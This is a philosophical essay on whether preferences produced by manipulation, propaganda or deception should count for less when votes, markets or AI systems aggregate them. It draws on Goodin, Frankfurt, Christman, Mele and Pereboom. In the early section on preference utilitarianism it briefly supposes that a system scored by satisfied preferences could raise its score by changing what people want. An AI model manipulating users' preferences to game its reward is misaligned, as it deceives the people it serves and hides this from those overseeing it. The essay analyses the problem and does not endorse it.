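# Discounting Preferences Produced by Manipulation, Propaganda or the System That Counts Them

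## What does it mean to count a preference for less because of its origin?

Elections, markets, cost-benefit analyses and some AI systems reach decisions by adding up what people want. To discount a preference is to give it less than full weight in that sum or, at the extreme, no weight. People have proposed discounts on many grounds. The question here is whether a preference should count for less because of its origin, when a manipulator, a propaganda campaign or the institution doing the counting caused someone to have it. This is mainly a question in moral and political philosophy, but it also arises in economics and law.

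### Preferences and aggregators

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y", unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. A preference also differs from a choice. A smoker who keeps failing to quit chooses cigarettes but may well prefer not to smoke.

Social choice theory is the formal study of how groups turn individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or judgments, into collective outputs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). An aggregator is any procedure or institution that turns many people's preferences into one decision or ranking. Examples include a referendum, a ministry's cost-benefit analysis, and a chatbot trained on users' ratings of its answers.

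The political theorist Elster (1986) describes a standard setting in which the task is to derive a social ordering from individuals' preferences. Each person's preferences must cover every pair of options and be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences can meet both conditions however the person came to hold them. If one voter spent a month reading and a liar misled another, their ballots may still be identical, and the formula that combines the ballots will treat them alike.

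Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* helps explain why a preference's origin might matter. Preference utilitarianism is the view that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction. Satisfaction can be raised by changing the facts to fit people's preferences or by changing the preferences to fit the facts. Zinke thinks the second is sometimes the right aim, and helping a friend stop pining for a job that has gone to someone else is a plausible example. But an aggregator that is scored by satisfied preferences can also do well by changing what people want and leaving the world as it was, and the final tally won't show which method it used.

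### Laundering, and two kinds of objection

The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the name "laundering" to filtering or correcting preferences before counting them. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin 1995) starts from a problem for any morality that judges outcomes by whether people get what they want. Such a morality treats the benefit a starving person gets from food and the benefit a sadist gets from his sadism as the same sort of thing. The usual remedy is to give people rights that hold whatever others want. Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too early, and that if some preferences are "dirty", we should first see whether we can launder them.

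Goodin contrasts two ways to filter preferences. A constitutional right filters outputs, by blocking the result after the majority's wish has been counted, while laundering filters inputs, by refusing to count the wish at all. He prefers laundering for degrading preferences, because a state that weighs a wish to humiliate someone has already shown that person disrespect, even if the wish is outweighed. He also looks for grounds for laundering in the person's own preferences. If a man wishes he did not have a certain craving, an official who ignores the craving is still going by what the man wants.

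Sadism is objectionable because of what the sadist wants, whether he acquired the taste from his father, a film or long private reflection. Much of the later discussion of laundering is limited to cases like this. The legal scholar Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, treats them under headings such as external preferences (roughly, preferences about what other people should get) and antisocial ones. An objection to a preference's origin doesn't depend on what the preference is for. It can apply to a preference for something decent, such as a new road, if fraud produced the preference.

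Some preferences are open to objection for both their content and their origin, such as a hatred that a propaganda ministry has stirred up. The two objections need separate arguments, because the ugliness of a preference does not prove anything about its cause. What follows is only about objections to origin.

### Five ways to come to want something

Suppose a town has to decide whether to allow a waste incinerator. An engineer shows a doubtful resident the emission records of a similar plant, lets her check them and answers her questions. This is rational persuasion, because he offers reasons and leaves her to weigh them. A canvasser who has noticed that another resident is lonely manipulates her by falsely hinting that the neighbours will drop her if she votes no. The company behind the plant uses propaganda when it fills local radio and billboards for a year with advertisements about clear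 skies and happy children.

The other two do not require anyone to be trying to win the vote. Residents whose council has refused weekly rubbish collection for decades may stop wanting it, usually without noticing the change. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. A man who grew up beside an older plant and found that the lorries bothered him more than the smoke formed his preference through ordinary learning, as people do when they pick up tastes and values from parents, schools and friends.

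These overlap in some cases, since a propaganda campaign can contain good arguments and a parent can manipulate a child. Still, most people who would discount any preferences would discount those produced by the canvasser before those produced by the engineer, but they have trouble explaining why.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on a definition. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most accounts into three families.

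One family of accounts defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this fits subliminal messages and hypnosis, as popularly imagined, but misses nearly everything else, since even someone being guilt-tripped is still deliberating. A looser version, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend, identifies manipulation with hidden influence. It fits an experiment that Sunstein describes in *Manipulation* (2025). In 2012 Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, and users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer themselves. But nagging and peer pressure aren't hidden, and most people call them manipulative. If we loosen the idea again to cover any non-rational influence, graphic warnings about smoking become manipulation, and so does dressing up for a job interview.

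According to trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something trivial. Iago's treatment of Othello is the standard example. In Goodin's early and demanding version from 1980, the interference must be deceptive and must also go against the putative will of the people it affects. Trickery accounts explain guilt trips well enough, but they again have difficulty with the nagging teenager, who deceives nobody.

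The pressure accounts start from the case of that teenager. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor has made it clear that refusing will upset her. The doctor has neither persuaded nor coerced him. Such pressure is plainly one way to manipulate people, but few theorists of pressure think it is the only way, and a quiet lie involves no pressure.

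Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure in his book *Manipulation* (2025). His Mistake Account holds that a manipulator works by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure produces an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the chooser's better judgment. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because someone who gives in to a sulking friend may have soberly judged that keeping the peace was worth it.

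Sunstein, a legal scholar, is less hopeful about a single definition and offers more than one account. He holds that we can say what manipulation is before deciding whether it is wrong. One of his test cases is a campaign advertisement that combines ugly photographs of an opponent with terrifying music and accurate quotations taken out of context. A rule against false statements would allow it. Cohen (2025) goes further and argues that manipulation is not inherently bad. He also holds that it has clear central cases but no sharp boundary. If he is right, an aggregator that wanted to exclude all manipulated preferences would have to choose a cutoff that the concept doesn't determine.

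The difference between trickery and pressure matters for discounting because pressure can change a person's vote without changing her preference. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) introduces manipulation as a way to get a person to *do* something she was not initially inclined to do, which leaves open whether she comes to *want* it. The resident who votes yes because she fears her neighbours may prefer all along that the plant never be built. Her ballot misreports her preference, and a secret vote might fix that. A resident who believes a forged emissions report really does prefer the plant, so a secret vote would not help. Discounting by origin mainly concerns people like this second resident.

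### Propaganda

Propaganda is organised mass communication meant to produce attitudes that serve the sender, whether or not its content is false. *What is propaganda* (Alexander, 2026) quotes older definitions from the political theorist Hans Morgenthau and a NATO handbook, which also depend on the sponsor's benefit rather than on truth. *What Is Propaganda, and How Does It Differ From Persuasion?* (Jowett and O'Donnell, 2018) gives the example of a film John Ford made for the American government to strengthen support for the war. It combined real footage he had shot of the battle of Midway with scenes of a family at home. When his editor asked whether it would be a propaganda film, Ford forbade him to use the word again.

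Many theorists want a stronger definition, on which propaganda exploits or causes irrationality. Hyska (2023), in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, argues that two classes of propaganda lack this connection to irrationality. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* defends the view that political propaganda is always bad, against philosophers who think it can be neutral or even good. The neutral definition is safer here. If propaganda were defective by definition, calling a campaign propaganda would settle the disputed question of whether its effects should be discounted.

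Propaganda affects a count differently from a lone canvasser because one campaign pushes everyone it reaches in the same direction, while the effects of a thousand private manipulators with different aims may roughly cancel out.

### Four responses to a tainted preference

An aggregator that finds a preference tainted could exclude it, give it less weight, replace it with a corrected one, or void the decision and ask again. Goodin's term covers the first three but not the fourth, which replaces the old total with a new one.

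Suppose 100 residents vote on the incinerator, and 55 support it. Of those supporters, 20 opposed it until a deceptive campaign changed their minds. Assume, generously, that everyone knows which 20.

| Response | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone in full | 55 | 45 | Passes |
| Exclude the 20 | 35 | 45 | Fails |
| Give the 20 half weight | 45 | 45 | Tie |
| Restore the earlier view of the 20 | 35 | 65 | Fails heavily |
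| Void the vote and ask again | ? | ? | Unknown |

If *w* is the weight on each of the 20 votes, support comes to 35 + 20*w* against 45, so the proposal passes only if *w* is above one half. The tie at half weight is specific to these numbers, but the dependence on *w* is general. Here the proposal passes at a weight of 0.6 and fails at 0.4, and it is hard to see what would justify choosing one over the other.

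Exclusion is lenient in one respect, though it looks like the severe option. The campaign moved 20 votes from the opposition to the supporters, and exclusion takes them from the supporters without returning them to the opposition. A deceptive campaign can therefore still win after the aggregator has excluded every vote it produced. If honest opinion stood at 48 to 52 and the campaign moved 10 people, the vote would be 58 to 42. Excluding those 10 leaves 48 to 42, so the proposal still passes, though it would have failed without the deception.

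Correction avoids this, at the cost of a bigger claim. It needs a baseline, the comparison case without the campaign, and the baseline is not simply what people thought last year. If 3 of the 20 would have come round anyway after talking to the engineer, the right figures in the first example are 38 to 62. Somebody has to estimate that number and then cast 20 votes on other people's behalf. (Where the taint is a specific false belief, correction looks more tractable, and it raises problems of its own.)

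Asking again returns the decision to the residents. It takes time and money, and it works only if exposing the lie undoes its effect. If all 20 hear the truth and still vote yes, it is unclear whether they have now made up their own minds or the campaign is still influencing them.

### Evidence, consent or an equal say

Which response fits depends on why the aggregator was counting the preference, and there are at least three reasons it might.

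A system that counts preferences may treat them as evidence of welfare. A cost-benefit analyst, for example, asks what residents would pay for cleaner air because their answers are evidence of how clean air would affect their lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, few philosophers now think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off. On this reading, a bad origin matters because it makes a preference less reliable as evidence. Giving the preference less weight makes sense, but correcting for the distortion makes more sense. If residents were deceived into wanting a plant, but other evidence shows that it would be good for them, the deception is no reason to count their welfare differently.

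A preference may instead count as consent. If the company needs a homeowner's permission to run a pipe under her garden, her signature makes permissible what would otherwise be trespass. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, and half-valid consent is a strange notion. If the company manipulated her into signing, it can't substitute the answer she would otherwise have given. It has to ask her again, even if the pipe would only benefit her.

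In an election, a preference is also a person's equal say in the outcome. Officials count a vote without requiring proof that it serves the voter's welfare, and votes cast out of ignorance or spite count in full. When a vote is understood as an equal say, excluding the 20 deceived voters looks like the worst option, since they lose their votes while the people who deceived them keep theirs. A defect in a preference's origin might still be a good reason to hold the vote again, but it is a much weaker reason to give some citizens half a vote.

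A referendum plausibly involves all three at once, which may be why intuitions about the 55 to 45 case pull in different directions.

### Every preference has outside causes

Everyone's preferences are shaped partly by things outside them. The resident whom the engineer persuaded would have voted differently if he had stayed at home that day. An outside cause therefore cannot be the reason for discounting a preference, because every ballot has one. Applying the same discount to all 100 residents would leave the proportions at 55 to 45, and excluding every preference with an outside cause would leave no votes.

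Influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that deliberate influence is no worse than any other kind. Defenders of nudges, which are small deliberate changes to how a choice appears, sometimes draw that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the example of a man on a packed subway train who can't help bumping into people. That doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

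The reply is sound, but it concerns only the conduct of the person doing the influencing. An aggregator has to decide how much weight to give the resulting preference, and the two judgments can differ. The same entry describes a woman who has decided on her own to leave an abusive partner, and a friend who manipulates her into not going back. Perhaps he should have found a better way, but few would conclude that her wish to stay away deserves less weight. Adaptive preferences, meanwhile, can seem suspect even when no one has been manipulated.

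Discounting a preference because of its origin requires a formation criterion, a condition on how a preference must have arisen to count in full. The criterion has to distinguish one resident's trust in the company, produced by a forged leaflet, from another's distrust of all companies, learned from their mother. This is difficult because both influences came from outside, neither resident agreed to be influenced, and both may be unable to say when the influence took hold.

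## Is a preference made one's own by its place in the mind now or by its history?

A theory of autonomy, or self-government, might identify which preferences are a person's own, and so separate the trust produced by the forged leaflet from the distrust learned from a mother. A person's own preferences would count in full, and there might be a case for discounting the rest. John Christman points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that almost any judgment about someone's welfare presumes that her preferences are in some important sense hers. But outside causes shape everyone, so "hers" can't mean "free of outside causes".

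On a structural theory, a preference is autonomous if it is related in the right way to the person's other present attitudes, whereas on a historical theory it is autonomous only if it was formed in the right way. A structural theorist could in principle tell whether the resident's preference is autonomous by examining her mind today, but a historical theorist would also need to know how she formed it.

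### Wanting to want something

The best-known structural theory comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves someone to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. A therapist who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting the craving to move him. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition in favour of that craving.

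Frankfurt compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take it and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. When it loses, he can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict has desires but doesn't care which of them wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict's will is not free, since he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But Frankfurt also thinks he takes it freely, and that his endorsement has made the desire his own. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, explains that comparing the unwilling and willing addicts is useful because both lack control over what they do but differ in whether the action expresses the self.

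Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility, but an aggregator could easily turn his theory into a rule that discounts the unwilling addict's craving and counts the willing addict's in full. Goodin relies on much the same idea when he proposes that an official may ignore a craving that a person wishes he didn't have. The rule wouldn't require people to think carefully about which desires they want to act on, because Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and puts no restriction on their basis.

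According to Christman, Gerald Dworkin's early theory was essentially the same, holding that people are autonomous when they identify with the desires that move them. Dworkin later changed his mind about identification. His 1988 definition, quoted in Knutzen's *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (2020), describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order ones. Dworkin also required "procedural independence", meaning the absence of coercion, manipulation and the like. This extra condition gives the right answer about the forged leaflet, but an aggregator can't apply it without already knowing which influences are manipulative, and that is what a formation criterion was meant to help determine.

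Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, draws a different line within the mind, between desiring something and valuing it, which means judging it good or worth pursuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking it would be good in any way. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would give, when calm and not deceiving himself, as defining a good and defensible life. Together with his factual beliefs, they produce his judgments about what to do. An action is unfree when something other than these judgments moves him.

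Watson's examples include desires that come from upbringing. A woman who was taught as a child that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it as an adult, though she now sees no reason to stay married. Watson puts this aversion in the same class as hunger or lust, because it persists whatever she thinks. If she still believed that divorce was wrong, the same upbringing would have given her a value. Watson can therefore criticise some products of upbringing without criticising all of them, but he distinguishes them by the person's present judgment.

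### What makes the higher-order desire one's own?

Watson also gave the standard objection to Frankfurt, which is that second-order volitions are only desires too. If a man wants a cigarette and also wants not to be moved by that want, his two desires conflict, and it is unclear why the higher one should represent him. He could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton addict is to his cravings. If a third-order desire must endorse the second-order one, a fourth must endorse the third, and so on without end.

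Frankfurt saw this regress in 1971. He replied that a person can identify "decisively" with a desire, and that the commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. Watson thinks this stops the regress arbitrarily, because deciding not to ask any more questions does not explain why the last answer had authority. And if commitment is what matters, people can commit directly to a course of action. He thinks people mostly deliberate about what is worth doing, and only occasionally about which of their desires should win.

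Frankfurt later wrote of wholeheartedness, which is roughly identification without inner division. In *Autonomous by default* (2012), Michael Quante reads this language as an answer to the regress, not as a description of how people ordinarily exercise autonomy. Frankfurt also came to require that the person be satisfied with her higher-order desire. In *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Sayre-McCord and Smith explain satisfaction as the absence of any still higher-order aversion to that desire. This is a better reply to the regress than Frankfurt's from 1971, because the absence of an aversion isn't another desire and so needs no endorsement.

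But the same reply also helps manipulators. Suppose the company could implant a wish for the incinerator in the resident. If it did so clumsily, she would be puzzled by her new enthusiasm and wish it would go away, so on Frankfurt's theory the preference wouldn't be hers. If the company also implanted the second-order volition and removed any aversion to the wish, the preference would count as hers. An aggregator that followed the theory would therefore discount clumsily implanted preferences but give full weight to those implanted skillfully.

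Watson's theory has the same weakness, because the company could implant a value. He says a person can criticise some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values, so if the company had replaced all of them, she would have no standpoint from which to object. Requiring her attitudes to form a coherent whole doesn't help either. Christman argues that brainwashers could give someone an integrated set of desires, and that severe enough conditioning could direct her whole life coherently.

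Frankfurt accepts the consequence, at least for responsibility. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, he allows that a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted may still be fully responsible for taking the drug. That seems defensible as a claim about blame. It is less persuasive as a reason to treat the addict's liking for the drug as evidence of what is good for him, or to let whoever addicted him benefit from his vote.

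### Christman's conditions

Christman's response was to make the history of a desire part of the test. Alfred Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the 1991 version in full. In paraphrase, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she was attending to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection (or would not have been);
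3. the reflection in question was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

The first condition also covers how a person would have reacted to the development of her preference, because people rarely watch their own tastes develop. The woman who learned to distrust companies from her mother probably never thought about it, so we have to ask what she would have done if she had. The second condition covers people who don't resist because something has disabled their judgment. For the third, Christman requires only that the woman's preferences be transitive and that the beliefs behind them not be openly inconsistent, since hardly anyone could meet a stricter standard. Mele notices that this condition applies only to the past (or imagined) reflection, so a person could meet it and have become quite irrational since. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require present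 rationality too.

Christman's theory, like Frankfurt's, is procedural because it places no limit on what an autonomous person may want. He also doesn't think that any method of forming desires rules out autonomy in itself. He argues that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For example, a retired man might pay a hypnotist to make him fond of gardening.

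Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, soon admitted that a person's view of a desire can differ from her view of how she got it. Someone may love being able to play the piano but hate the way her crotchety teacher taught her. She might well have resisted the process, but it would be odd to conclude that her love of the piano isn't hers.

His 2009 revision handles the pianist's case better, because she can resent her teacher without rejecting her own attachment to the piano. Under the conditions Quante quotes, a person must be competent to form intentions on the basis of the attitude and must have a general capacity for critical reflection. She is autonomous if she would not be alienated from the attitude after sustained, undistorted reflection on it, over a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of the processes that gave rise to it. To be alienated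 is to feel and judge that the attitude cannot be part of an acceptable story of her own life.

Christman chose non-alienation over identification because he found identification ambiguous. It could mean acknowledging that one has a trait, which is too weak, or approving of it wholeheartedly, which most of us can't do for most of our traits. Quante replies that alienation is ambiguous in the same way. The standard is again very demanding if mild discomfort counts as alienation, but it excludes very little if only deep alienation counts. Quante thinks Christman has to mean deep alienation.

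### A believer, a beekeeper and a deceived voter

A woman's parents raised her in their faith, and she is content with it. She wants to believe and has no objection to wanting this, so she passes Frankfurt's test, and presumably Watson's. Christman's 1991 test is awkward to apply because she was six when the process began, and we have to decide whether to imagine a child attending to it or an adult in the child's place. His 2009 test avoids this problem because we imagine her reflecting as she is now. She may realise that with other parents she would probably have had another religion, but plenty of believers have had that thought without wanting to disown their faith. If her church taught her that questioning leads to damnation, though, fear would distort her reflection, and her calm would be poor evidence that the faith is her own. Two equally contented members of the same religion could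 therefore get different verdicts. I count this in favour of the historical theory, because it lets us criticise some religious upbringings without condemning them all.

If a stage hypnotist secretly makes a man passionate about beekeeping, the man passes Frankfurt's test as long as he likes his new passion, even if the hypnotist implanted the liking too. He probably fails Christman's 1991 test, since most people who noticed a stranger doing this to them would resist. But he could pass the 2009 test, because if he were told the whole story a year later, he might be angry with the hypnotist and still think the bees were the best thing in his life. Christman's two versions can therefore give different results in a plain case of manipulation, because under the 2009 version it is enough for someone to forgive a preference's history or stop caring about that history.

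The resident who read a forged emissions report prefers the incinerator and endorses her preference, so she passes both structural tests. The reason is especially clear on Watson's theory, since the forger changed one of her factual beliefs and left her values alone. On Christman's 1991 version, the answer depends on what "attending to the process" includes. If she attends only to what she can see, she sees herself reading a report and has nothing to resist, but if she also sees the forgery, she would surely resist. The 2009 version settles this by requiring an adequate description, which would have to include the forgery.

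Even then, "alienation" is a strange word for her situation. She would say she had been wrong about the emissions, and she probably wouldn't mention her life story. The 2009 test applies to "basic organizing values and commitments", and a view about one incinerator is usually neither. Most of what aggregators count is more like a view about an incinerator than like religious faith, so extending the test to ordinary votes and purchases needs its own argument.

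### Objections to the historical test

We often cannot know whether someone would have resisted, or would feel alienated. Christman concedes that hypothetical tests are "notoriously problematic", because irrelevant accidents could affect the imagined situation. The resident might reject her preference if a friend told her about the forgery but defend it if a smug opponent did. Imagining her reflection "over a variety of conditions" reduces the influence of any one accident, but leaves unclear what to conclude if she would be alienated in half of them and comfortable in the rest.

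A more serious worry is that the influence may have shaped the reflection itself. Christman makes this objection to a rival theory, on which people are autonomous if they still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. Strong enough conditioning could make them identify with it even then. Christman instead excludes factors that inhibit or distort reflection, which works for fear, drugs and exhaustion. It works less well for someone whom a movement has taught to value loyalty above everything. She can think slowly and clearly about her training, apply the standard it gave her, and approve. She passes Christman's test unless we call the standard itself a distortion, and then we need a reason that doesn't apply equally to standards people learn from their parents. Mele raises a related problem using implanted values.

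People also forget how most of their preferences formed, and few could say when they began to dislike waste plants. The hypothetical form of the test helps a little because the person doesn't have to remember her history, but somebody still has to know it to describe it to her. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that tests of reflection appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. In 1991 he held that motives need only be open to reflection under normal conditions, and that a person who needs therapy to reflect on them needs therapy to be autonomous. This position is consistent, but it would be alarming for an electoral commission to tell voters that they need therapy to be autonomous.

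Mikhail Valdman avoids the problem of lost origins by looking at a later part of a desire's history. According to the summary in *Autonomy and History* (2014), he thinks that deliberating about a desire, and concluding that it deserves to be kept and acted on, is necessary and sufficient for autonomy, however the desire began. The beekeeper's desire could qualify as autonomous after an evening's thought. But people never deliberate about most of what they want, so the theory would exclude a great many harmless preferences. It would also count the deceived resident's preference as autonomous if she had thought hard about the forged report.

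Knutzen argues that procedural theories are arbitrary in treating ignorance of facts, but not blindness to genuine values, as a threat to autonomy. An aggregator has a practical reason to accept this asymmetry. It can often establish that a report is forged without taking a side on what residents ought to value. Officials who discounted votes for blindness to genuine values would be judging what people want while claiming to judge how they came to want it.

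### What an aggregator would have to observe

A ballot paper or a purchase records only what someone chose. Each theory requires further information:

| Theory | What the aggregator would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she wants this preference to move her, and whether she has any higher-order aversion to that |
| Watson | Whether the preference agrees with what she would judge worth pursuing in a cool and honest moment |
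| Christman 1991 | How the preference developed, whether she resisted or would have, and what was inhibiting her reflection |
| Christman 2009 | An adequate history of the attitude, how she would react to it in varied conditions, and whether anything would distort her reaction |

The structural theories are much easier to apply. A survey could ask people whether they are glad to have a preference, and many could answer. But the survey would identify unwilling addicts and miss contented victims of manipulation, so its results can't justify discounting preferences for their bad origins.

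An aggregator could void the vote and actually run something like the 2009 test, by telling the residents about the forged report, giving them time to think and asking them again. The aggregator then doesn't have to guess what each resident would say, or weight individual ballots. This still doesn't help with residents whose standards of judgment the campaign has changed.

If the aggregator tries to sort people instead, it will make two kinds of mistakes, which Jonathan Pugh (2020) describes in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*. A standard that is too demanding denies authority to people whose decisions deserve respect, and one that is too lax grants authority to decisions that lack the justification autonomy would give them. Suppose that a campaign deceived 50 voters in 1,000 and that a test correctly classifies 90% of both the deceived and the undeceived. It would identify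 45 of the deceived voters and wrongly flag 95 of the others, so about two thirds of the people whose votes were discounted would not have been deceived. No test of alienation is known to be nearly that accurate.

Joel Anderson's *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) criticises both structural and historical versions of the higher-order approach for failing to explain how people claim autonomy, dispute it and resolve the dispute. Quante proposes that theories of autonomy should have a default-and-challenge structure, which presumes autonomy until someone gives a reason to doubt it. This structure suits an aggregator well, because it would count every preference in full unless a challenger produced specific evidence about the preference's history, such as the forged report. Residents wouldn't have to prove that their preferences were their own, which few of them could do, and a challenger would need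 to show more than that a resident got a preference from their mother.

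## Can an implanted value become the person's own?

Ann and Beth are philosophers in the same department. Ann has built up her devotion to her work over the years, and she enjoys almost every minute of her twelve-hour days. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined through long reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values overnight, without either woman's knowledge. Beth is now as devoted as Ann, and when she reflects critically on her new life, she fully approves of it.

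Alfred Mele published this case in 1995, and Taylor (2015), in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, quotes it at length. Mele expects us to judge that Ann's devotion is her own and that Beth's isn't. Since the two women now have the same relevant attitudes, a structural theory such as Frankfurt's can't explain the difference. The explanation must lie in what happened to Beth, and it should also settle whether the devotion could ever become her own.

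### Bypassing and unsheddable values

Mele's explanation combines how Beth got her new values with how hard they are to lose. The brainwashers bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, producing the values without engaging those capacities. According to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, these include the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. Beth's new values are also practically unsheddable. Very roughly, Mele calls a value unsheddable if a person can neither eradicate nor significantly weaken it over a given stretch of time. Beth's values are "practically" unsheddable because her actual psychology and circumstances prevent her from losing them, even though losing them is logically possible.

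The argument depends on both bypassing and unsheddability. Ann may be just as unable as Beth to stop caring about philosophy, but she came to care about it in the ordinary way. If the brainwashers had given Beth a whim she could easily drop, keeping it would have been partly her own doing.

Taylor describes a different Beth. Ann visits her one evening and argues that she is wasting her talent. Beth disagrees at first, thinks about it overnight and changes her mind. This change is as fast as the one the dean caused, and another person also prompted it, but Ann gave Beth reasons and left her to assess them. Bypassing explains why only the brainwashed Beth has a complaint. It would also distinguish a resident whom the engineer persuaded about the incinerator from one whose enthusiasm came from a device in her brain.

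In another of Taylor's variations, the dean's team arranges for Beth to reflect critically for a year before she makes the change. Taylor warns that we can't disqualify her just because the impetus to reflect came from outside her, since Ann's original motives did too. A defender of Mele can reply that the team bypassed Beth's capacities when it rearranged her motives. That seems right, but someone who watched only her year of reflection couldn't know it.

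Mele's explanation does not cover every suspect preference. The resident who believed the forged emissions report read and assessed it, so the forger used her capacities rather than bypassing them. She could also shed her preference as soon as she learned the truth. If bypassing and unsheddability were the only grounds for a discount, her preference would count in full, so discounting preferences produced by deception needs a separate argument.

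The explanation is at least neutral about what people value. In a later pair of Mele's cases, psychologists give Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth, the values of Chuck, who has deliberately made himself a wholehearted killer. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour and kills them. In the reverse case, Chuck receives Sally's values and starts doing charitable deeds. Many people would blame Sally less than Chuck, and many would also hesitate to give the new Chuck credit. An official who discounted implanted cruelty but counted implanted generosity in full would be objecting to the content of preferences, whatever he said about their origin.

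### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for the much broader conclusion that people could not be morally responsible if determinism were true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think people could be morally responsible even if it were true. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr set out Pereboom's four cases, in each of which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons.

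In case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic and guarantees that he will decide to kill. In case 2, they have programmed him in advance to reason that way. In case 3, he grows up in an egoistic society that instils the same tendencies. In case 4, he acquires them in an ordinary deterministic world without any manipulators. Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions throughout, because his reasoning responds to reasons and his decision agrees with his higher-order attitudes. Pereboom then argues as follows:

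1. Plum is not responsible in case 1.
2. Cases 1 and 2 do not differ in any way that matters to responsibility, and the same is true of cases 2 and 3, and of cases 3 and 4.
3. So Plum is not responsible in any of the four cases.
4. The best explanation is that factors beyond his control causally determined his decision.
5. In a deterministic world, such factors determine every decision, so nobody there is responsible.

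In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom says he means responsibility in the sense of "basic desert". Roughly, a person responsible in this sense deserves blame just for knowingly doing wrong, whether or not blaming him does any good.

"Hard-line" replies reject premise 1. Frankfurt thinks that how freely or autonomously someone acts doesn't depend on the origin of the conditions that lead him to act, so Plum can be responsible even in case 1. Michael McKenna's reply is more cautious. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in case 4, so she should be agnostic about it. If adjacent cases don't differ, she should be agnostic about case 1 too. This uses premise 2 against Pereboom, but it requires doubting a verdict about the button that most people would consider obvious.

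"Soft-line" replies reject premise 2. Mele and others hold that some manipulation bypasses a person's capacities and that ordinary causes don't. This reply works well for Beth and Sally, but less well when the manipulation comes before the capacities exist. Mele himself imagines a goddess, Diana, who creates a zygote knowing that it will grow into Ernie, who will perform a certain action 30 years later. Ernie develops normally, and no one ever bypasses his capacities. De Marco and Cyr observe that people who take the soft line on some cases often take the hard line on others. That is consistent, though Pereboom can keep looking for a new case that meets whatever condition soft-liners propose.

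Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, proposes instead that the neuroscientists mask Plum's rational abilities. He still has them, but the manipulation prevents them from working normally, much as packing a glass in foam stops it breaking without making it less fragile. This explanation fits the button in case 1, but it is harder to apply to Beth, who still seems to reason normally after the brainwashers have left, though from different values.

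All these arguments rely heavily on what philosophers expect people to judge. Latham and Tierney, who reply to Pereboom using ideas from P. F. Strawson, have tested their view in empirical studies. Studies of lay judgement can help establish whether the verdict on Plum is common outside philosophy, but not whether it is correct. And someone who excuses Plum for the killing might still think he should have a vote.

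### Blame and a say in the decision

The same argument can be made about a preference for the incinerator instead of a killing. A resident might prefer the incinerator because of a device in her brain, programming in infancy, an upbringing in a company town or the usual mixture of causes. If the preference produced by the device shouldn't count, and no difference between one case and the next is relevant, then nobody's preference should count. Pereboom can accept his conclusion, because people could in principle stop blaming one another in the basic-desert sense. An aggregator can't accept the parallel conclusion and still reach a decision, so it must either count the preference produced by the device or identify a relevant difference between the cases.

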